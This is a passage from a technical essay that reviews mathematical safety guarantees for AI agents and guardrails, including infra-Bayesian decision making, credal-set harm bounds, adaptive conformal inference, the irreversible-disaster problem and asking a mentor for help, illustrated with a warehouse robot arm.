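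Kusum proves a similar result for a mixture over programs with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device from the grain-of-truth results. That class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even-numbered bits and copies the learner's own forecasts on the odd-numbered ones. Such a hypothesis cannot lose to the learner on the odd-numbered bits, so it avoids Copy's fate. More generally, let a rule confine the probability of each next bit to a computable interval, and let $d_t$ be the distance from the learner's forecast to that interval. If the true process obeys the rule, then

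$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \le (K + c)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the interval's endpoints and $c$ is a constant. Kusum's learner is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, but no computer can run it.

### Choosing by the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the credal set, and picks the action for which this value is highest:

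$$\max_a \min_{\mu \in C(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r].$$

Here $C(a)$ contains the distributions that the hypothesis allows if the agent takes action $a$, and $r$ is the reward.

Suppose the arm earns 1 point for delivering a crate safely and 0 for dropping it, and having a person carry the crate earns 0.6. If the agent must choose before anyone inspects the crate, using the arm has a worst case of 0, so the agent calls a person. If it can inspect the crate first, it uses the arm for intact crates and a person for cracked ones.

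Gelb gives another reason for using the worst case. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, is offered bets on two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50 percent chance of either answer. A correct bet wins \$1.10 and a wrong one loses \$1, so Bob expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But an opponent who can predict both the answers and Bob's bets chooses which question to ask. Three quarters of the time, Bob is wrong about at least one question and the opponent asks one he gets wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. An infra-Bayesian makes no assumption about which question the opponent will choose, finds that every way of betting has a negative worst case, and refuses to bet. A guardrail is in Bob's position if an agent searches for actions that the guardrail misjudges.

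Learning from observations is more complicated than in ordinary Bayesian inference. Kosoy says in the AXRP interview that updating every distribution in the set separately can make an agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. She and Appel therefore attach a number to each distribution for the value the plan would have had in the situations that did not arise. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

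### The 2025 regret bound

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that, in each of $T$ rounds, chooses an action, receives an observation and collects a known reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations. The model counts as true if every observation is drawn from a distribution in the set for the chosen action. That distribution may change every round and depend on everything the agent has done.

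Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward that model $M$ allows for action $a$. Regret is the gap between the best worst-case value under $M$ and what the agent earns, in the least favourable environment that fits $M$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) = \max_{\text{environments fitting } M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big).$$

Their general bound for any model in the class is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + B + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

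The coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up while its forecasts cannot be used to tell the models apart to within $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the forecasts' total error is at most $\beta$ and their total overestimate of reward is at most $B$. For a finite class of $N$ models, Appel and Kosoy construct a forecaster with $\beta = \ln(2N/\delta)$ and $B$ proportional to $\sqrt T$. If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ also shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so average regret per round tends to zero.

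They also apply the method to tasks with several steps. With $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and a condition limiting the total reward per episode, regret grows as

$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\,T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, the new bound is about $707\sqrt T$, so even without the constants and logarithms it gives no useful limit before 500,000 episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match it.

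The benchmark can be easy to meet. In the crate example, the rule alone guarantees only 0.6 points per crate, because every crate might be cracked. An agent that never uses the arm has no regret by this measure, even if nearly all the crates are intact. But several models can be true at once, and the guarantee holds for each true model in the class. If another model in the class correctly bounds the chance of a crack at 10 percent per crate, the agent must approach 0.96 points per crate.

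The bound also assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes. Each episode starts fresh, so an accident in one cannot ruin the next. Suppose instead that the agent must pull one of two levers, one of which permanently destroys the warehouse, and nothing indicates which is safe. Any strategy has at least a 50% chance of disaster in one of the two possible worlds, so its regret there grows in proportion to $T$. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces such traps as part of ordinary reinforcement learning theory, and replacing single distributions with credal sets does not remove them. A theorem about irreversible mistakes needs a further assumption, such as the absence of traps or a mentor who can warn of them.

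### The 2026 experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four slot-machine problems.

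The next machine had two arms whose reward probabilities could change at every step, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent started out certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range, and some of these priors favour the first arm. In the worst case, pulling the first arm yields 0.5 less per step than pulling the better arm, while pulling the second yields 0.3 less. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

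The "trap bandit" tests learning. One arm gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that rewards more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both the safe and risky worlds possible without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents assign the risky world a prior probability, and either choose the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or use Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn from the posterior. Regret here is relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

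| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior weight on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
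| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a bad prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with a good prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent, because it kept avoiding the better arm.

These results provide little evidence about non-realizability. The Bayesian agents with the bad prior still gave the risky world a weight of 1 percent, so their hypothesis class included the truth. A guardrail that used the highest harm estimate in the plausible set, with a threshold of 0.001, would have taken the risky hypothesis into account from the start.

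Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the accuracy and all the payoffs in advance. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems whose state doesn't change. Its regret still grows in proportion to time, which doesn't contradict the $\sqrt T$ bound because that bound uses the less demanding worst-case benchmark.

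### A harm bound built on credal sets

A guardrail could use credal sets by taking the highest probability of harm under any member of any plausible set. To bound the real risk, it must keep a set that contains the true process. Bengio and colleagues' proof for a single true hypothesis can be adapted to this requirement, although the following version does not appear in their paper.

Let each credal hypothesis $C_i$ state a probability for some bits and leave the others open. When a bit arrives, the learner leaves the weight of a hypothesis unchanged if it makes no prediction for that bit. The learner multiplies every other weight by $p_i/m$, where $p_i$ is the probability that $C_i$ gave to the observed value and $m$ is the weighted average of these probabilities. Now let $C^*$ contain the true process, and let $W_t$ be the inverse of its weight. On the open bits, $W_t$ does not change.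 On the others, the true probability equals the one that $C^*$ states, so it cancels as in the original proof and $W_t$ does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, $C^*$ stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha < \delta P(C^*)$. Then

$$f_t(\text{truth}) \le \max_{\mu \in C^*} f_t(\mu) \le \max_{i \in \text{plausible set}}\; \max_{\mu \in C_i} f_t(\mu),$$

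where $f_t$ is the probability of harm.

In the warehouse, the credal version of Copy makes no prediction about cracks, so it loses no weight when crates arrive intact. Its weight never falls below one half. When a cracked crate arrives, the guardrail reports a risk of 100 percent, even if no cracked crate has arrived before.

A partial rule can also have a much larger prior weight than a program for the whole world. If the rule takes 20 bits, its weight is about one in a million, and a threshold just below $10^{-8}$ is enough when $\delta = 0.01$.

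It is unclear whether anyone has published a harm bound of this kind. Appel and Kosoy come close, because their algorithm discards models whose predictions differ too much from its forecasts, and a true model remains through all $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the observations record harm, the highest harm probability among the remaining models bounds the true probability of harm. They do not draw this conclusion because they study reward. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) infers a credal set from several training sets and bounds a model's risk when the data distribution varies. Risk here means average loss, as in PAC-Bayes theory, not the danger of one proposed action.

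The credal bound still needs a form of realizability. Kosoy says in the AXRP interview that the agent learns if the real world lies inside one of its sets. If the arm holds on to one cracked crate in a thousand, the exact rule that it drops every cracked crate is false, and the first one it holds reduces the rule's posterior weight to zero. The designer could instead allow any drop probability between 90 and 100 percent for a cracked crate, and a version of the proof covers such ranges. But the designer still has to choose a range that contains the true probability, including for lifts at speeds nobody has tried.

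Wider sets of distributions are more likely to contain the true one but give weaker bounds. The set of all distributions always contains it, but allows a 100 percent risk for every action. The rule about cracked crates has the same problem before inspection, because it doesn't determine whether the next crate is cracked. A guardrail that must decide before inspection therefore rejects every lift, even if only one crate in a million is cracked.

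Taking the maximum over several sets makes this worse. A hypothesis that describes only the weather may be true, but it allows a 100 percent risk of dropping any crate. Data about crates never reduce its weight, so it would block every lift as long as its weather forecasts stayed accurate. The designer would have to admit only hypotheses that limit the risk in every situation where the arm should be allowed to act. The data contain no information about an untried action, so the limit on its risk comes from the designer's assumptions.

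## Guarantees for arbitrary data, and asking for help

A guardrail built on credal sets still needs one of its sets to contain the real process. Other guarantees assume nothing about the data and hold even if an adversary chooses each observation after seeing the forecast. One limits a Bayesian learner's total log loss and another limits how often a prediction fails, but neither limits the harm from a single action.

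### A limit on total log loss

The limit on a Bayesian learner's excess log loss has a short proof. Let $x_{1:n}$ be any sequence of observations, and let $p_j(x_{1:n})$ be the probability that hypothesis $j$ gives to the whole sequence. The learner's successive forecasts multiply to the average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior:

$$m(x_{1:n}) = \sum_j P(j)\,p_j(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; P(i)\,p_i(x_{1:n}).$$

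The inequality holds for every hypothesis $i$ because no term in the sum is negative. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln m(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\ln p_i(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{P(i)}.$$

The left-hand side is the learner's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total for hypothesis $i$. The proof never averages over possible data, so the bound holds for each individual sequence. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the learner's total loss can exceed that of the hypothesis by at most $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats, however long the sequence is. Over 10,000 observations, that averages less than 0.001 nats per observation.

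A single forecast can account for the whole 6.9 nats. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,000 predicts that the robot arm is certain to injure someone the first time it runs at double speed. The other hypotheses rule this out, and all the hypotheses make the same predictions at the usual speed. The learner therefore puts the risk at 0.1 percent. If the operator runs the arm at double speed and it injures someone, the learner's loss on that observation is 6.9 nats. The correct hypothesis then has all the weight, and the learner will never again do worse than it. The bound has held throughout, but the learner needed the injury to find the correct hypothesis.

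### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal inference adds a margin of error to the forecasts of any model, however poor. Suppose a program predicts how far the arm will swing on each lift, and the operator wants an upper limit that the arm exceeds on only 10 percent of lifts. The program calculates how much previous swings exceeded their predictions, finds the margin that would have covered 90 percent of them, and adds it to the next prediction. This works if the lifts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, which is no longer true if a joint is wearing out.

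Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the condition by adjusting the margin after every observation. Let $r$ be the target failure rate and $r_t$ the rate that the program aims for on lift $t$. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the arm exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. For a fixed step size $\gamma$, the update is

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma\,(r - e_t).$$

(Gibbs and Candès write $\alpha$ for $r$.) A failure lowers $r_t$, which widens the next margin, and a success raises it slightly. If $r_t$ falls below 0, the program sets no limit at all, so the next lift cannot be a failure. If $r_t$ rises above 1, the next lift is always a failure. The value of $r_t$ therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates gives $r_{T+1} = r_1 + \gamma\sum_t (r - e_t)$, and rearranging this gives

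$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - r\right| \le \frac{\max\{r_1,\,1-r_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

Gibbs and Candès used $r = r_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$ in their experiments. With these values, the right-hand side is 0.0181 after 10,000 lifts, so the limit fails on between 8.2 and 11.8 percent of lifts, whatever the data. In a test on stock market volatility, a version with a constant $r_t$ failed far too often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's failure rate, measured over two-year windows, stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

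This guarantee suits forecasting better than safety. The program adjusts when it fails less often than its target as well as when it fails more often, so a good record makes it less careful. Each success raises $r_t$ by 0.0005, and after about 1,800 successes in a row the program would set a limit that is certain to fail. Setting the target to zero avoids this, but the program could still fail 21 times before $r_t$ fell below 0, and from then on it would set no limit. The failures can also all occur on the same kind of lift. If a tenth of the crates are cracked, a program can meet a 10 percent target by failing on every cracked crate and no others.

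For arbitrary data, a guarantee about the average over all predictions replaces a guarantee for each one, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls the result weaker. Some recent work extends the average guarantee to harder conditions. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) considers programs that report predictions only at selected times, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers arbitrary data with only partial feedback about the outcomes.

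Other researchers want reliable predictions at each moment. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a program can meet the long-run target without learning anything from the data, for example by setting no limit on nine lifts out of ten and an impossible limit on the tenth. They get a stronger result by assuming that the observations are independent, although their distribution may change suddenly or gradually. Their program checks for such changes and updates the data it uses for the margin. They bound the gap between the true success probability and the target, summed over all rounds. But the program can detect a change only from data that arrive after it, so the first lifts after a joint starts slipping would still use the old margin.

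Strictly enforcing the average failure rate can make individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, require the failure rate to stay within a constant times $T^{-b}$ of the target on every sequence, and ask how accurate the program can be if the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution. In the worst case, the total gap between the true and target probabilities grows at least as fast as $T^{\max\{1/2,\,b\}}$. This is no worse than without the requirement if $b$ is at most one half, but a larger $b$ makes the gap grow faster. Even with a perfect program, whose limit fails with a probability of exactly 10 percent on each lift, the number of failures over 10,000 lifts has a standard deviation of 30. To keep the number of failures closer to 1,000 than that, a program must deliberately set some limits too wide and others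 too narrow. Gibbs and Candès's fixed step size corresponds to $b = 1$, where the average gap per lift never shrinks to zero.

### Two worlds that look the same until it is too late

Like PAC-Bayes bounds, the log-loss bound and adaptive conformal inference limit only totals or averages. Both work by correcting errors after they happen, so neither helps if the first error is fatal. A simple argument shows that no other method of learning from observations can rule out a fatal first error without some further assumption.

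Suppose there are two possible worlds, Safe and Fatal, that produce observations with the same probabilities until the agent takes a certain action. That action is harmless and useful in Safe but causes an irreversible disaster in Fatal. The agent chooses actions by some rule that may be random and may use everything it has seen.

At the first step, the agent has seen nothing that could distinguish the worlds, so it takes the action with the same probability in both. If it does not take the action, its next observation has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does its next choice. The same argument applies at every later step, so the probability $p$ of ever taking the action is the same in both worlds. The agent therefore causes a disaster in Fatal with probability $p$ and forgoes the benefit in Safe with probability $1-p$, and randomizing can lower one of these probabilities only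 by raising the other. A rule that always refuses has $p = 0$ and never gets the benefit, while a rule that eventually acts has $p = 1$ and always causes the disaster in Fatal.

More data and computing power don't change $p$. A guardrail that uses the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues handles the problem by refusing the action in both worlds, as long as Fatal is in the class and has enough weight to stay in the plausible set. Without Fatal in the class, the guardrail would approve the action.

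*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent must choose, like the earlier one that had to pull one of two levers. The paper notes that much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover, or by judging it only on what it does from its current position. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by the second standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

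Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove in *Learning When Not to Learn* that the option to abstain does not always protect an agent from large losses. In each of $T$ rounds, their agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts. Every situation it meets is at distance $T$ from the situations it knows. Acting always earns 1 in a good world and $1 - LT$ in a bad one, where $L$ limits how fast the reward can change with distance. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, the agent loses 999 by acting once in the bad world and forgoes 1,000 by never acting in the good one. Every rule for choosing when to act therefore has an expected loss of about 500 or more in at least one of the worlds. They also show that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone.

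They also prove a positive result. If acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation, and the reward changes at a limited rate with distance, the agent can explore outward from there, because a mistake near familiar ground can do only a little harm. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss per round tends to zero. This agent needs no mentor, but dangers must grow gradually. It could learn that heavier crates strain the arm a little more, but not that a joint fails without warning above a certain weight.

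### The pessimistic agent

A mentor can solve the two-worlds problem by giving the agent information about an action before the agent tries it. If the mentor knows whether the world is Safe or Fatal and chooses accordingly, the agent can infer which it is from the mentor's choice.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that learns from a mentor. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the environment by posterior weight and adds them to a set, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95 percent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over this set, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does over a credal set.

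This pessimism would keep the agent from trying anything new, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. Before each action, it draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. It defers if this figure exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove, without giving rates, that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's.

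Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. The event can be any condition on the history and the agent's next action, as long as a program can check it within certain limits on time and memory. Running the arm at double speed is an example. The proof works as follows:

- Take the true hypothesis and make an altered copy, which gives the same predictions until $E$ happens and zero reward forever afterwards. The class contains the copy because checking for $E$ takes little extra computation.
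- Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $c_E w$ the prior weight of the copy. Until $E$ happens, the two fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$.
- The martingale argument behind Proposition 4.2 limits how far the weight of the true hypothesis can fall, and therefore how far the weight of the copy can fall.
- While the copy is among the hypotheses the agent consults, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

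The result is

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

With $w = 0.001$ and $c_E = 0.01$, a 99 percent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.9999999. Designers do not have to know in advance which events are bad, because the agent avoids every simple enough event that has no precedent, including harmless ones. Once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer applies to it.

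For any given event, some $\beta$ makes the agent cautious enough, but no single $\beta$ below 1 does so for every event. Cohen and Hutter show this with a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer who counts its choices will become almost certain that they don't come from a fair coin, an event that the mentor would be unlikely to cause.

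The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class, and the necessary $\beta$ depends on that environment's prior weight. As with the harm bound, the requirement becomes extreme if the true hypothesis has a long program, although a period of supervised operation can raise the weight. Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption innocuous for a class as large as all computable environments, but they acknowledge that the posterior over such a class is intractable.

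The true hypothesis matters less in this proof than in the 2025 harm bound. The altered copy predicts zero reward after $E$ whether or not $E$ is harmful, so the original hypothesis only has to keep enough weight and can be false. In a finite class, at least one hypothesis always keeps enough weight. Suppose a class has ten hypotheses, each with an altered copy that has a hundredth of its weight. At least one of these pairs always has at least a tenth of the posterior, so its copy has at least 0.099 percent. With $\beta = 0.9995$, the agent always consults at least one copy and is never the first to cause $E$, even if all ten hypotheses are false.

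This extension is not in Cohen and Hutter's paper. Its drawback is that the designer has to name $E$ to include the altered copies in a finite class, and could then just forbid $E$. Cohen and Hutter's infinite class covers events that nobody has named, but the posterior can spread over more and more of its hypotheses, and the proof guarantees a minimum weight only for the true one.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

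Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without hypotheses about the environment. In each of $T$ rounds, their agent sees a situation $x_t$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. Let $s_t(x,a)$ be the probability that round $t$ passes without a catastrophe if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its extra harm is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus its own:

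$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t(x_t, a_t).$$

The aim is for both $R_T$ and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero as the number of rounds grows. This is much stricter than the usual goal in online learning, where only the average loss per round has to vanish and the total can keep growing.

To transfer what it learns, the agent relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For some constant $L$ and all situations $x$ and $x'$,

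$$|s_t(x,\pi(x)) - s_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In words, the mentor's action for one situation is almost as safe as the right action in a similar situation.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and at most 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent has to guess in at least 90 percent of the rounds, and about half of those guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 0.005 percent, and 0.0025 percent on average, so 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding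 a catastrophe.

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If an adversary chooses the situations, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that the adversary can force on the best possible learner. If no small region of situations is too probable, a finite VC dimension is enough. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers.

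The agent keeps a weight on each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. To keep learning, it asks the mentor for help in a small, random share of rounds. In every other round, it picks an action using the weights, then looks for the most similar situation in which it has seen the mentor take that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help.

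This procedure limits harm in two ways, and the 2025 paper's version shows how they combine. The agent asks at random about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ times, which keeps the number of wrong choices to around $T^{1/(2n+2)}$. It acts on a choice only within a distance of $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ from a situation in which the mentor chose the same action, so each mistake adds a risk of at most $L\,T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Multiplying the two, and leaving out constants and logarithms, gives a total extra risk of

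$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. When one number describes each situation ($n = 1$), this factor is about 0.03 after a million rounds. With ten, it is 0.53, so the agent would ask about half the time and the limit on harm would be of little use. The factor reaches 0.01 after $10^8$ rounds with one number and $10^{44}$ with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are poor when $n$ is large and suggest that pre-deployment data could improve them.

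The 2025 paper also covers environments where actions have lasting consequences. It compares the agent's reward with the mentor's, each following its own path from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids loses reward in every later round. The total gap grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the average gap per round tends to zero. Earlier results of this kind needed stronger assumptions. For example, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but her proof assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

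### What the mentor has to know

Plaut and colleagues replace realizability about the world with three other assumptions: a safe mentor, a known class that contains the mentor's policy, and local generalization. In their 2025 paper, they also call the second assumption realizability. Realizability is often easier to satisfy for a mentor's policy than for the world. A foreman's rule for when to stop the arm may depend on a few readings, such as speed and load, even if a full model of the warehouse would need thousands of variables. The assumption is less plausible for a mentor who relies on long experience that nobody has put into words.

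Local generalization is plausible when risk changes smoothly, as it might with the weight of a crate, but it fails at a sharp threshold. Suppose a joint slips at speeds above exactly one metre per second, and slipping causes an accident 90 percent of the time. The foreman approves lifts just below that speed and refuses them just above it. An approved lift and a refused one can be arbitrarily close in speed, so no finite $L$ satisfies the condition. Plaut and colleagues reply that the condition may hold under some other description of the situation, and that the agent doesn't need to know which description, as long as it can measure how far each situation is from earlier ones. But a description that puts the two speeds far apart already contains the information that the threshold matters. The 2025 paper compares the requirement to measure this distance to a perfect detector of unfamiliar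 situations, which does not yet exist.

The bounds on harm are also relative to the mentor. If the mentor is a foreman with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident on each lift, he has only a 37 percent chance of completing a million lifts without one, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that an application without one may not be worth pursuing. Cohen and Hutter add that people can be safe without being good judges of danger. Because a mentor who would never cause a complicated failure may not recognise when an agent is heading towards one, Cohen and Hutter let the mentor choose actions rather than rely on the mentor to step in.

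The mentor may know no more than the agent about an action that nobody has tried. If the foreman has never seen the arm run at double speed, his answer will be the same in Safe and in Fatal. If he refuses, the agent is safe but gives up the benefit. If he approves, the agent causes the disaster in Fatal, but its extra harm relative to the mentor is zero.
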